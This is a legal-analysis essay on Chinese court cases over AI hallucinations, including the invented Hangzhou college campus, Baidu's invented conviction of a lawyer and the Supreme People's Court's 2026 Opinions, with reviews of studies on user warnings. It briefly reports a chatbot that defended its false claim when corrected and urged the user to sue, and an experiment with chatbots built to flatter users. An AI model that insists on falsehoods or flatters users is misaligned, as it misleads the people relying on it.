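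Checking every answer would make users wait and cause many needless refusals, and some false answers would still get through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a million answers a day, of which 2% are false, and that a checker catches 80% of the false answers but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. The checker would stop 16,000 false answers and miss 4,000. It would also flag 49,000 correct answers, so about three out of four flags would be mistakes.

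Preventing false answers is more practical when the subject is narrow and has an authoritative source. The company could have collected the colleges' official admissions pages before the end of June, limited answers about campuses to what those pages contained, and had the app refer users to the college when it found nothing there. This would not have required checking answers about poetry or cooking. The court was right that the company could not verify everything, but the company might still have been able to verify answers about campuses.

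### Do warnings change what users do?

The court expected prominent notices to keep users from relying too much on the chatbot. Experiments so far give little reason to think that a general notice would do this.

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a notice almost identical to those that chatbots display. The study gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, each student saw advice, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

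This does not prove that such warnings are useless. The students gave the advice much less weight than people in earlier experiments had given to advisers, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. A school-leaver who trusts the chatbot might react differently. The estimate is also imprecise, and the warning could have had any effect from halving the odds of a change to more than doubling them.

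Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about flattery in a larger experiment, with 2,610 participants. Each participant discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot set up to take their side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. When it warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, people trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective. But they were still about as convinced they were right, and no more willing to make amends. People may find flattery harder to discount than a wrong address, and the researchers leave open whether warnings about factual mistakes also fail.

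Training does not fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those offered ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about six invented cases than those offered correct suggestions.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review that tabulates 18 studies, concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures examined. Source citations work better, probably because they make an answer easier to check. Telling users where a particular system tends to fail also looks promising, though the evidence is limited. Explanations can backfire by making people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. None of the studies compared topics of different risk within one experiment, so nobody has yet shown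 that a special warning on, say, university admissions would make applicants more careful.

A notice that doesn't change users' behaviour much can still be fair to them, because it tells them what they are getting. But if the aim is to make users rely less on the chatbot, the evidence favours a link to the college's admissions page over a general notice.

### Which premises hold in late 2026

Developers still cannot eliminate hallucinations in a chatbot that tries to answer everything. In his comment for 浙江法治报, Cheng Xiao limited this claim to current technical measures. Kalai and colleagues reject the stronger view that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a system would be of little use for anything else, but it shows that providers partly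 choose their error rate when they decide how often a chatbot should decline to answer. As models become better at declining, it becomes less convincing for providers to explain a confident false answer by saying that the technology makes mistakes.

Providers still cannot check every output, but this is becoming a weaker defence. Automatic checks work well enough that a court can reasonably ask whether a provider checked its answers to a particular class of questions, especially one that has official sources and comes up at a predictable time of year.

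Retrieval has become a better precaution since 2025, which strengthens the case for the court's decision to count it in the company's favour. But the same evidence means a company deserves less credit for merely having retrieval. A provider should be able to show that its app searches when a question requires it and bases its answers on the results.

The court's confidence in general notices has the least support. Most of the experiments appeared after the judgment, so the judges can't be faulted for not knowing about them in December 2025. A company whose app gave the same answer today could still cite its welcome page, but would find it harder to explain why the app had not opened the college's website.

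## What loss would the user have had to prove?

Even if Liang had proved that a simple search would have prevented the false answer, he could not have won damages without also proving a loss. According to the King & Wood Mallesons note on CTILS, the company argued that he had not established any "actual and compensable loss". He had no evidence that a loss had actually happened, and the losses he alleged were also of a kind that tort law compensates less readily than physical injury or property damage.

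### Pure economic loss

Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information and pursuing his rights. The court classed all of this as pure economic loss because the false answer had not injured anyone or damaged his property.

Suppose a builder carelessly cuts the power cable to a street. A fishmonger's stock thaws and rots, so he has lost property. The restaurant next door has to close for the evening and loses its takings, but its property is intact. The restaurant's loss is purely economic, even if it is larger than the fishmonger's. Courts in many countries are wary of such claims because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. Here, for example, the restaurant's waiters also lose their tips, and its suppliers lose orders.

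The worry is real here because a chatbot can repeat the same false answer to thousands of users, who may pass it on to others. It is weaker for Liang, because he was a registered user who had asked the question, and the company could probably have checked its records to see how many others had asked about that college.

Article 1165 protects "rights and interests" in general, so its wording does not exclude pure economic loss. The Hangzhou court did not exclude such loss either, but according to the People's Court Daily text, it also required a breach of a duty of care.

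To claim damages under the ordinary fault rule, Liang would have had to prove that the company had been careless, even if the false answer had led to an injury to his health. The court's finding that the company had taken reasonable care settled both wrongfulness and fault.

The classification mattered more for what Liang had to prove about harm. Xu Wei, whose article on damages deals mainly with personality rights and intellectual property, argues that when a model outputs someone's private information, that is damage in itself, and how often it does so affects only the amount. Xu would also treat a false statement about a person as preliminary evidence of harm to reputation, which the provider would then have to rebut. Claimants in these cases can start from the output alone, while Liang had to show that the output had changed something outside the chat.

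In 浙江法治报, Xinhua mentions complaints that some users lost money by investing on an AI's advice and that others delayed medical treatment because of one. An investor may have lost far more than Liang and be able to prove it with bank statements, but his loss is still purely economic. A patient whose illness worsened has suffered an injury to his health, which the law protects against infringement by anyone.

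Sun Haoliang of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writing in the Legal Daily, distinguishes generative AI from self-driving cars because it mainly outputs digital information and does not directly cause bodily harm. The patient was also harmed indirectly, through his own decision, but his illness is still not an economic loss. The King & Wood Mallesons note leaves open what further precautions a provider would owe if a hallucination led to mental harm or death, especially among children, old people and the mentally vulnerable.

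### The evidence for each loss

In Chinese civil procedure, a party generally has to prove the facts he relies on, normally by showing that they are highly probable. Liang offered no valid evidence that he had suffered any of the alleged damage. The published accounts do not divide the ¥9,999 among the three losses.

To claim for a missed chance at a college place, Liang would have had to show that he had meant to apply to a particular college, that he was eligible, and that he could no longer apply. The chance may not have been his, since 杭州日报 and Li report that he was asking for a sibling. If so, he could have claimed for his own expenses, but the lost place would have been the loss of the sibling, who was not the claimant.

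Chinese courts can award damages for a lost education. In 2001 the Shandong High People's Court awarded them to Qi Yuling after another woman used Qi's name to take her place at a vocational school. But Qi could prove that she had won the place and that someone had deliberately stolen it. The theft of her name also infringed a personality right, so her loss was not purely economic.

The company told users in a notice to check the content, and a careful applicant would have looked at the college's website even if the chatbot's answer had been correct. Liang could therefore have claimed at most the cost of extra checking that the false answer caused, such as a journey to the town or a paid consultation, and he would have needed a receipt. He could have recovered both this cost and the loss of his chance only if he had checked too late, since someone who checks in time does not miss his chance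 because of the error.

The user could not have counted the cost of his lawsuit as the loss he had to prove, because every claimant could then create a loss by suing. Xu Wei considers it beyond doubt that the victim of a personality-rights infringement can recover reasonable investigation costs. Copyright holders can also recover what they reasonably spend on stopping an infringement. But in both situations, there is already an infringement. Chinese litigants also normally pay their own lawyers, unless a statute or an agreement provides otherwise.

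### Adequate causation

The court went on to causation and applied the test of adequate causation (相当因果关系), which Chinese lawyers took over from German legal thinking. The test has two parts:

- The harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.
- Conduct of that kind ordinarily leads to harm of that kind, or at least makes it considerably more likely.

Suppose a careless cyclist breaks a pedestrian's leg, and the pedestrian is then burned when lightning strikes the ambulance taking him to hospital. Without the accident, he would not have been in the ambulance. But careless cycling does not make lightning more likely, so the cyclist pays for the leg but not the burns.

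The accounts of the judgment name the test but don't define it. They report the finding that the false information had not materially entered into or influenced Liang's decision about where to apply. That is a failure at the first step, and the timeline supports the finding. Xinhua reports that Liang found the error by consulting several sources, and he corrected the chatbot in the same conversation. He therefore knew that the campus did not exist when he made any later choice of college.

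The false answer could have caused the user a loss only before he discovered the error. He might have suffered one if the application period had closed by then, or if he had already submitted a choice he could not change. A dated application record would have shown this, but he produced no such evidence.

Liang would probably have met the requirement that the loss be an ordinary consequence of the error. People ask where a college has its campuses to decide whether to apply, so a false answer can easily lead to a bad choice. The court's finding depends instead on what Liang knew and when, so it should not prevent a later claimant from showing that a chatbot's error caused a loss.

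The expense most closely linked to the chatbot was Liang's lawsuit, because its output included advice to sue. But by then Liang knew that the chatbot had invented a campus and defended the claim when corrected. A court could fairly find that he followed its legal advice at his own risk.

### An applicant who misses a deadline

Suppose another applicant asks the same app on 29 June when applications to a college close. The app gives 5 July, but the true deadline is 2 July. She tries to apply on 4 July and finds the system closed. She has a dated screenshot of the answer, the college's official notice, and a message she sent her parents on 30 June saying she would wait because the app had given the deadline as 5 July. Her exam score is well above the college's usual minimum. She pays ¥15,000 to enrol at a school that prepares students to retake the exam, and has the receipt.

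| What the claimant must prove | Liang | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a duty of care, needed because the loss is purely economic | Not proved | Not proved if the company took the same care |
| Fault | Not proved | Not proved if the company took the same care |
| Damage | No valid evidence | Proved by the closed application and the receipt |
| Causation | The answer did not materially affect his decision | Proved by the message and the dates |

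The message to her parents is the most valuable evidence. Without it, the company could argue that she had forgotten the deadline or heard the wrong date from a friend. Zhu Xiaofeng considers causation particularly hard to prove when AI generates false personal information. A user who acts on AI advice has a similar difficulty, because few people record why they made a decision.

On the other hand, being told the wrong deadline makes a user much more likely to miss the real one, so the harm was an ordinary consequence of the error. Her decision to wait does not break the chain of causation, because she waited on the strength of the answer. Xu Wei would relieve the provider of liability when a third person uses a model's output to commit their own wrong, but nobody did that here.

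She would still lose if the court accepted the company's notices and technical measures as it did in Liang's case. To win, she would have to identify a failure of care, such as not showing an immediate warning beside an answer about a deadline, or not having the app search for a date that changes every year. The company holds the records of whether the app searched. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in a Beijing News commentary on the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinions, describes a rule that may help her. If a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's claim that they are unfavourable to the holder.

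If she proved a lack of care, the court would have to calculate her damages. Suppose past admissions suggest that she had an 80% chance of a place. A judge could consider that high enough to treat her admission as established and award the full ¥15,000, or could value the lost chance itself and award 80% of that, ¥12,000. The Civil Code has no general rule for choosing between these methods. Xu notes that courts in principle compensate only damage that has already happened, unless the evidence shows that future damage is very likely, so she would do better to wait for the receipt before suing.

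The company could then argue that she should have checked the date. Under Article 1173, a court may reduce damages if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. If the court held her half responsible, she would receive ¥7,500 or ¥6,000.

Under these rules, a user who checks the answer, as Liang did and as the court advises, usually has no loss to claim. A user who trusts it may have a real loss, but the provider can object that the user should have checked. Wu argues that providers should not be able to rely automatically on a user's contributory negligence, even where the user's own conduct directly caused the harm. This seems right for an app that offers to look up information, because a user who relies on it for a simple date is using it as advertised. A court should therefore consider how easily the user could have checked and how clearly the app had said to do so, instead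 of treating every failure to check as the user's fault.

### Would a contract claim have served him better?

A claim for breach of the user agreement, which Liang had accepted, would have suited this kind of loss better. Contracts are largely about money, so a party who breaks one ordinarily has to compensate the other for purely economic loss. Under Article 577 of the Civil Code, a party is liable if it does not perform as agreed, generally whether or not it was careless. Under Article 584, damages include the gains that proper performance would have brought, up to what the party in breach could have foreseen when it made the contract.

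Liang would have struggled to identify a promise that the company had broken. The agreement warned that content might be inaccurate, so one false answer was not necessarily a breach. If a contract does not specify the quality of performance, Article 511 refers to national and industry standards or, if there are none, to the usual standard or one that suits the contract's purpose. Liang could have argued that an app for looking up information must be reasonably reliable whatever its warnings. A court would probably have responded by comparing the app with similar ones, as the judges did for the tort claim. If the company was obliged only to make proper efforts, he would have had to show that its efforts fell short, so not having to prove fault would have helped him little.

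None of the accounts mentions that Liang paid for the app. If he did not, a court might have borrowed Article 929's rule that unpaid agents are liable only for losses they cause intentionally or through gross negligence.

The rules on standard terms could have removed some of the company's protection. Under Article 496, a customer can treat an important term as not part of the contract if the business did not properly draw attention to it. Article 498 resolves doubts about a standard term's meaning against the business that wrote it. Article 506 voids any term that excludes liability for personal injury, or for property loss that a party causes intentionally or through gross negligence.

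But the company had displayed its warning prominently. Telling users that answers may be wrong also describes the service, and differs from excluding liability even for gross carelessness. The rules mainly protect users from unfair terms. Even if a court had struck out the warning, Liang would still have had to prove a promise of accuracy and a loss.

### Consumer protection law

Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law offers a remedy that does not depend on the size of the loss. A business that defrauds a consumer owes extra damages of three times the price, with a minimum of ¥500. Three times the price of a free app is zero, so Liang would have had to persuade the court that the minimum applies even when the consumer paid nothing.

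Liang would also have had to prove fraud, which generally requires an intention to deceive. A false sentence from a model does not show that the company meant to mislead anyone, particularly when the same page told users to check the content. Article 20 requires businesses to give consumers true information about their goods and services, but this means information about the app, such as what it can do and how reliable it is, and Liang's complaint was about what the app said about a college. He would have had a better argument if the company had advertised the app's answers as always correct.

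The September 2026 opinions do not fill this gap. According to a People's Court Daily report, their consumer rules deal with algorithms that charge customers unreasonably different prices and with AI imitations of celebrities used to promote goods. The report mentions punitive damages for the fake endorsements when they amount to fraud, since a seller who fakes a celebrity's face knows the endorsement is false.

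## Why was Baidu held liable when its AI invented a lawyer's conviction?

Liang's claim would have been stronger if the false answer had injured a right that the law protects against everyone. Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in the eastern city of Nanjing, had such a claim. In September 2024, "AI Smart Answer" (AI智能回答), a feature of the search engine Baidu that writes its own replies to searches, generated a false statement that Li had been sentenced to three years in prison. He sued Baidu for defamation and won both at trial and on appeal, but he received a written apology and no money.

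### The false answer and the complaints

Li regularly searched for his own name. Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), which quotes the judgment, dates the first evidence to 25 September 2024. That day, Baidu's drop-down suggestions and related searches included questions about whether Li had gone to prison, how much money his case involved and when he got out.

The AI answers were sometimes correct. For a query about how many years ago Li had left prison, the feature generated a reply that he was still practising and that nothing indicated he had ever been in prison. On 30 September, however, the query "how many years did lawyer Li Xiaoliang get" produced the answer "three years", with the explanation that the defendant Li Xiaoliang had committed the crime of causing an explosion. A photograph of Li in his lawyer's robe appeared beside the answer.

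The conviction may have belonged to someone else with the lawyer's name. A screenshot shows that the answer linked to a page whose title described it as the criminal judgment in a Li Xiaoliang explosion case, and Baidu told the appeal court that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about a person with the same name. The People's Court Daily's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) instead says that the AI invented the criminal sentence and that it was not based on any real judgment. The statement about the lawyer was false either way, but preventing such errors depends on their cause. A system that confuses two people needs a better identity check, and looking up more documents may not help.

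Li sent a lawyer's letter to Baidu's legal department on 27 September. He also complained by email, through Baidu's advertising hotline and through Beijing's government hotline. Baidu and the government hotline replied, and callers followed up to ask whether he was satisfied. He was not satisfied because, by his account, Baidu had either left the content up or let it come back.

The letter was therefore dated three days before the false answer that Li recorded. The People's Court Daily reports that he wrote to Baidu after seeing that answer, but Red Star News gives more precise dates, taken from the judgment. The letter may have concerned the search suggestions and whatever the AI answers contained by then. If so, Baidu knew that its search pages were linking Li to crimes, but not necessarily that its AI had invented a criminal sentence for him.

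Li then sued in the Jiangbei New Area People's Court in Nanjing. He wanted Baidu to delete the false statements and, according to the Legal Daily, to post an apology at the top of its home page for eight months. He also claimed more than ¥450,000 for lost working time (¥150,000), mental distress and lost business.

Press accounts do not give the dates of the trial and appeal judgments. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had decided the appeal by 9 May 2026, when Red Star News covered it, and the People's Court Daily still called the decision recent in June. The appeal ruling probably came after the Hangzhou ruling of December 2025, although Baidu's false answer came nine months before the one in Liang's case. The trial judgment could have come before or after the Hangzhou ruling. Chinese media call Li's case the country's first defamation case over a large AI model, and they call the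 Hangzhou case the first tort suit over a hallucination. Both labels can be right only if they are read loosely.

### Baidu's defences

At the trial, Baidu said the feature answers queries by analysing material from across the web, so the content originally came from third-party sites. It also said it had dealt with the problem once it received Li's court papers. In a statement submitted after the hearing, it said the answer depended closely on Li's wording and was highly accidental, given the early state of Chinese AI at the time.

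On appeal, Baidu argued that the important words in the query were "Li Xiaoliang" and "how many years", that "lawyer" mattered less, and that the system had looked for the closest match. Baidu also argued that it could not have foreseen the harm. It relied on "technological neutrality", the idea that the supplier of a technology with proper uses should not be held responsible for every bad result.

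Li answered the argument about his wording by telling the appeal court that he would hardly have asked about his own prison sentence, and that he had clicked on a phrase Baidu recommended. If he is right, Baidu's software supplied both the answer and the question, which falsely assumed that Li had gone to prison.

Technological neutrality is a weaker defence for a company whose system composes text than for one whose product only copies it, as a photocopier does. Baidu did not choose each word, but its system generated the claim that the lawyer was a convicted criminal, which no user or website had written.

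### What the courts decided

Article 1024 of the Civil Code defines reputation as society's assessment of a person's character, standing, talent and credit. To win a defamation claim, Li had to show that a false statement identified him and lowered that assessment, and that Baidu was at fault.

The trial court found that the photograph made it clear who the answer was about. The words about an explosion and a prison sentence were plainly damaging and appeared in the answer section, a public online space, so they were bound to lower people's opinion of the lawyer. The court also found Baidu at fault because the company had used AI to process and combine the text and the picture.

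The appeal court dismissed Baidu's appeal and upheld the judgment. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the court "upheld an appeal", which could suggest that Baidu won. The report otherwise correctly describes the decision as holding providers accountable without imposing strict liability.

The People's Court Daily describes the distinction between "information integration" and "content output" as decisive. A traditional search engine gathers links to what others have written, while Baidu's feature produced and displayed a new statement. A provider that does this has a greater duty to review content and control risks. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, told the Legal Daily that Baidu therefore could not use the "safe harbour" for platforms. Until a company receives a complaint, this rule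 generally protects it from liability for other people's content that it merely carries.

The trial court did not hold Baidu liable for the drop-down suggestions and related searches, and the reports do not explain why. The reason may be that a suggestion is usually a question rather than an assertion, but "when did lawyer Li get out of prison" can mislead a reader almost as much as a false answer. Li produced evidence that suggestions about his arrest and crimes were still appearing on 30 April 2026, and he has considered a separate lawsuit over suggestions he regards as false.

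### An apology but no money

The court did not order Baidu to delete the false answer because both sides agreed at the hearing that it was gone. It chose a private written apology over a notice on Baidu's home page, partly to spare both sides further harm from publicity. This fits Article 1000 of the Civil Code, which requires an apology to be proportionate to the conduct and the reach of its effects. Far more people would have learned of the supposed conviction from an eight-month notice at the top of one of China's most visited websites than had probably seen the original answer.

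The court rejected the claims for money because Li had not proved his losses. The People's Court Daily and the Legal Daily report that the judges also considered the technology's early stage and Baidu's later remedial measures. These factors may explain the mild remedy, but they should not reduce compensation for a proven loss. If Li had shown that a client cancelled a ¥50,000 contract after reading the answer, his loss would have been the same however new the technology was.

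Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, approves of the result because it leaves AI companies room to make mistakes and improve. The judgment required little of Baidu, perhaps too little to change its behaviour. Baidu did not apologise within the ten days the judgment allowed, so Li had to apply for compulsory enforcement. Red Star News reported on 22 September 2026 that he had received the apology. In it, Baidu expressed regret but described hallucinations as hard to avoid anywhere in the world at the time. The company has applied for a retrial, and Li did not know in September whether a court would grant one.

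Li also found that Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin, no longer answered questions about him. When a Red Star reporter asked it who lawyer Li Xiaoliang was, it replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Nobody has confirmed that Baidu blocked the name. If it did, that was an easy way to keep Wenxin from inventing another conviction, but it could hurt Li, whose clients may look for him online.

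### Comparison with the Hangzhou case

| | Liang in Hangzhou | Li in Nanjing |
|---|---|---|
| Right harmed | None; he alleged only pure economic loss | Reputation, which is a personality right |
| Who was harmed | By his own account, the user who asked | The person whom the answer described, who had also made the search |
| Whether others saw the falsehood | No sign that anyone else saw it | The court treated the answer as public, but the reports identify no other reader |
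| Whether the provider knew | Liang corrected the chatbot; the accounts mention no complaint to the company before he sued | Li wrote to Baidu on 27 September 2024 and complained through other channels |
| What the provider did | The chatbot repeated the error until Liang supplied the official information; the company later adjusted its algorithm | Baidu replied to the complaints, and had deleted the false answer by the hearing |
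| Remedy | None | Written apology, no money |

Neither man proved a financial loss or received any money. The results differ because Li could obtain an apology for the injury to his reputation without proving such a loss. Liang had no comparable right, so his claim failed when he could not prove a loss.

Zhao Ang's Workers' Daily commentary, *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), compares the same two cases but explains the results differently. In Zhao's view, liability depends on whether the provider's care was proportionate to its control over the content and to how deeply it processed the information. That is a reasonable general standard, but depth of processing does not distinguish these cases, because the Hangzhou chatbot composed its answer about the campus at least as actively as Baidu's feature composed its answer about Li.

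If Baidu's feature had given the wrong address for Li's office, the processing would have been the same, but the error would not have lowered anyone's opinion of him. Cheng Xiao argues similarly in his paper on AI and defamation that a professor whom an AI describes as an associate professor can demand a correction but cannot sue for defamation. If Li had lost clients because of the wrong address, his loss would have been purely economic, and he would have faced much the same difficulties as Liang. If Liang's chatbot had falsely told him that the college's head was in prison for fraud, the head would have had a claim much like Li's.

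The duties the Hangzhou court set out allow for this difference. The Interim Measures expressly forbid harming other people's reputations, so an invented conviction falls under the strict duty to screen prohibited content far more clearly than an invented campus does.

Control matters if it means being able to take a particular precaution. Nobody can list in advance every fact that a chatbot might get wrong, but a search company can detect queries that combine a person's name with words such as "sentenced". It could then decline to answer, or at least leave out the photograph unless it has confirmed that the source is about the same person. Zhang Linghan and other scholars cited by the Legal Daily recommend lighter checks for everyday information, but say claims about crimes should be checked against an authoritative database or several independent sources.

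Li was also less able to protect himself than Liang. A warning that AI can make mistakes gives the user a reason to check, as Liang did, but it does much less for a person defamed by an answer, because he cannot make other readers check it. Both providers relied on the state of the technology, but that cannot explain the different results, because Baidu's error came earlier, when the technology was less advanced and the excuse was stronger.

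### Did anyone else need to see the answer?

Li discovered the false answer through his own search, and the reported reasoning does not fully address the problem this raises. Reputation is what other people think of someone, so a false statement normally has to reach at least one person other than the victim to damage it. Cheng argues that when an AI shows a falsehood only to the person it concerns, the provider has not published it, and that the provider is also not responsible if the victim then passes it on.

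Cheng disagrees with some scholars who would infer publication just because anyone can use the system. His reasons are that users word their questions differently, models give varying answers and developers keep changing the system. He makes an exception where someone else has seen the falsehood or is quite likely to, for example because the victim is a celebrity.

Li was not famous, but his case may still fall within the exception. Baidu was recommending the damaging question, so other users who searched for him could have submitted the same query with one click. This would be a stronger basis for the decision than the observation that the answer section is a public space. A judge applying Cheng's test would still want to know how often the query had produced the false answer, and Baidu's records should show that.

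The same reasoning makes the Nanjing decision harder to apply to a private chatbot. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about himself may have no defamation claim if it invents a conviction in a conversation that only he can see. But if a potential client asks about him and gets the same answer, the falsehood has reached the one third person that defamation requires.

### Would a prompt deletion have saved Baidu?

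The People's Court Daily sums up the decision as "whoever outputs it is responsible". In the same article, Xu Minchuan describes the principle as placing responsibility on whoever can control the generation. The two descriptions can lead to different results.

If Baidu had used a sound identity check that failed once, and had deleted the answer an hour after Li's first complaint, the newspaper's formula would still require it to apologise because it produced the false statement. Xu's might not, because he asks whether the company had filters, fact-checking and quick correction that matched what the technology allowed. He does not accept that a provider can avoid liability simply because it could not foresee the particular harm.

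The reports do not make clear which approach the courts took. The courts found Baidu at fault, so they did not formally impose strict liability, but the fault they described was mostly that Baidu had generated the defamatory answer. The reports do not identify a specific precaution that the judges thought Baidu should have taken. As reported, this reasoning comes close to treating the output itself as proof of fault, as Cheng did for prohibited content in a comment on the Hangzhou case.

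It is also unclear how much Li's complaints affected the outcome. The trial court considered Baidu's degree of fault when it chose the remedy, and ignoring warnings increases a company's fault. But if the AI's answer counted as Baidu's own statement, Li did not need to show that he had complained first. This uncertainty matters to later claimants because the Supreme People's Court adopted a notice rule for AI disputes in September 2026.

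### Image platforms and the Ultraman rulings

Providers can also be liable for content that their users help to make. The Hangzhou Internet Court's Ultraman judgment of 25 September 2024 concerned a platform for LoRA models, which are small add-ons that adapt an image generator to reproduce a particular character or style. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained add-ons on them and shared the add-ons, which let others generate recognisable Ultraman pictures.

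According to Hogan Lovells, the court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe copyright. It did not find direct infringement, because there was no evidence that the platform had supplied the pictures itself. Ultraman was a famous character, and the platform promoted Ultraman models on its home page, earned money from memberships, and said in its user agreement that it would not review uploads. It introduced checks only after the lawsuit began, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier.

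The court also gave weight to how reliably the add-ons worked. Ordinary AI images vary unpredictably, but an Ultraman add-on consistently produced Ultraman, so the platform should have foreseen the infringement. This partly answers the argument that AI output is random. A single answer about a campus or a lawyer is hard to predict, but a provider may know that a certain feature or type of query regularly causes problems.

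The rights holder asked for ¥300,000 and received ¥30,000. Only the rights holder appealed, objecting to the court's rejection of its additional claim for unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. In a separate Ultraman case in Guangdong, a court required another platform to set up a complaints channel, warn users about copyright and label AI-generated pictures.

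### Users who publish what an AI wrote

A user who publishes a false AI answer can also be liable. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由* (2026), posted on 31 March, describes a claim by a livestreaming agency over a video about one of its hosts, who had died. The defendant's video said that the host had streamed for 15 hours a day, that he had kept going on medicine and alcohol, and that his team had pressed him to continue after a doctor told him to rest. The agency asked for an apology and ¥30,000.

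The defendant blamed the AI and produced a screen recording to prove it. He had told the AI to write a script that discussed the death and encouraged people to look after their health. He then asked for material from online reports, and the AI searched several platforms and revised the text. He read out the result without checking it.

The court held that the defendant had a duty to verify the script before publishing it. He had not named his sources or checked whether they were credible, and he could not prove the claims about the working hours and the doctor. Viewers had already criticised the agency in the comments, which gave the court direct evidence of harm to the agency's reputation. The reports of Li's case mention no such evidence. The court ordered an apology and some compensation, and the judgment is in force. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online*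 (2026) dates the decision to March and adds that the defendant had failed to label the video as AI-generated.

A district court in Hangzhou also held a blogger liable for an AI-written article that presented an unrelated company as an important subsidiary of a well-known business. According to the Workers' Daily, he knew the text came from an AI and might be wrong, but he published it for profit without proper checks or a prominent label. The court ordered him to publish a correction and pay ¥30,000.

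These rulings do not clear the AI's provider of liability. Under Cheng's reasoning, an AI that gives a user a false statement about someone else has already published it to a third person, and the user who posts it online publishes it again. The agency in Beijing might therefore have had a claim against the provider too, but it would have had to prove fault. A script that accurately repeated the cited articles would have been difficult to challenge.

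## What did the Supreme People's Court's rules of September 2026 change?

By the summer of 2026, a court in Hangzhou had dismissed a claim over a campus that a chatbot had invented, and courts in Nanjing had made Baidu apologise for an invented conviction, but judges had no common rule for such cases. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidance for all judges, the Opinions on Hearing Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law, which took effect the same day.

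The official text has 24 articles. Under Article 3, liability for harm done through AI normally requires fault. Article 7 covers providers whose systems generate content that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, and another article covers AI products. These articles do little for a user in Liang's position. A person defamed by a chatbot now has a clearer way to make the provider act, but may find it harder to win damages for the time before they complained.

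### Rank of the Opinions and of the Hangzhou ruling

The Opinions rank below statutes, such as the Civil Code, and below judicial interpretations, which are the top court's general rules on how courts must apply a statute. Judicial interpretations have legal effect, and judges cite them as a basis for their decisions. A commission of the legislature reviews them and may require changes, as the legal blog Supreme People's Court Monitor explains in *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law*.

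The Opinions are a policy document. A judge can use them to explain a decision but has to base the decision on the Code or another law. Sarah Zhao, a lawyer at Rimon Law, writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions create no new law but carry significant practical authority. That seems right, since the judges who hear appeals use the same document.

The top court chose this form partly for speed. It drafts judicial interpretations slowly because it intends them to last, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026). A drafting group formed in 2025 consulted local courts, companies, scholars and government departments, but not the general public.

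The Hangzhou ruling ranks far lower. It binds only Liang and the company, and it comes from a court in the lowest of China's four tiers. Before September 2026, a judge elsewhere could have found it persuasive or decided the opposite. According to National Law Review, the AI cases that the Beijing Internet Court has publicised may also have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court selects them.

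A judgment can gain influence over later cases in two main ways. The top court can name it a guiding case, which other courts should follow in similar disputes, or add it to the People's Court Case Library, a database that opened in 2024. Judges must search the library for similar cases and take them into account, but they cannot use a library case as the legal basis of a judgment.

There is no public sign that Liang's case has entered the library. The People's Court Daily's account of the drafting, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), mentions both the library and the country's first hallucination case but does not connect them. The drafters reviewed library cases, along with questions that judges often ask on an internal advice platform.

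The ruling has probably had more influence than its rank suggests, because the drafters knew of it and started from the same rule of fault liability. But the newspaper mentions it only as a widely discussed case, alongside the one in which an invented conviction led to liability, and does not endorse either result.

A future judgment on a similar claim could carry more authority. The People's Court Daily reports that the Opinions encourage higher courts to take over cases that may establish a rule. Supreme People's Court Monitor notes that Zhang Jun, the top court's president, also favours guidance through cases, because interpretations and policy documents take longer to write.

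### Fault liability and its factors

Under Article 3, courts apply ordinary fault liability to AI unless a statute clearly provides for strict liability or presumed fault. Articles 1165 and 1166 of the Civil Code already required this, so the law has not formally changed. In practice, though, a judge can no longer easily treat AI as a special case on the grounds that it is opaque or risky. Scholars who want strict liability for chatbots now have to persuade the legislature to adopt it.

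The stated reason is similar to the one the Hangzhou court gave. According to the People's Daily, the top court wanted to avoid burdening a young industry so heavily that companies would lose interest in innovating. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told the state broadcaster CCTV that this had been the main controversy during the drafting, since many people feared that any rules would obstruct the technology.

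The exceptions in other statutes remain. Article 3 refers to, among others, the Personal Information Protection Law, which presumes fault when someone's handling of personal information causes harm. If a chatbot generates false information about a person, that person might therefore argue that the provider has to prove it was careful. Liang could not have used this argument, because his complaint concerned a college.

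Article 3 also lists factors for deciding whether someone was at fault and how serious the fault was. Most have a counterpart in the Hangzhou ruling.

| Factor in Article 3 | Closest point in the Hangzhou ruling |
|---|---|
| The specific setting in which people use the AI | A general-purpose app for writing text and looking up information |
| The system's degree of autonomy | The provider cannot sufficiently foresee and control the output, which the court gave as a reason against strict liability |
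| Transparency of the technology and of information about it | Notices about the app's limits |
| Potential risks and how far they reach | Special warnings where major interests are at stake, and stricter duties in health, counselling and companionship |
| Measures that developers and providers took against infringement, and what was technically possible | Retrieval and other safeguards, which the court compared with common practice in the industry |
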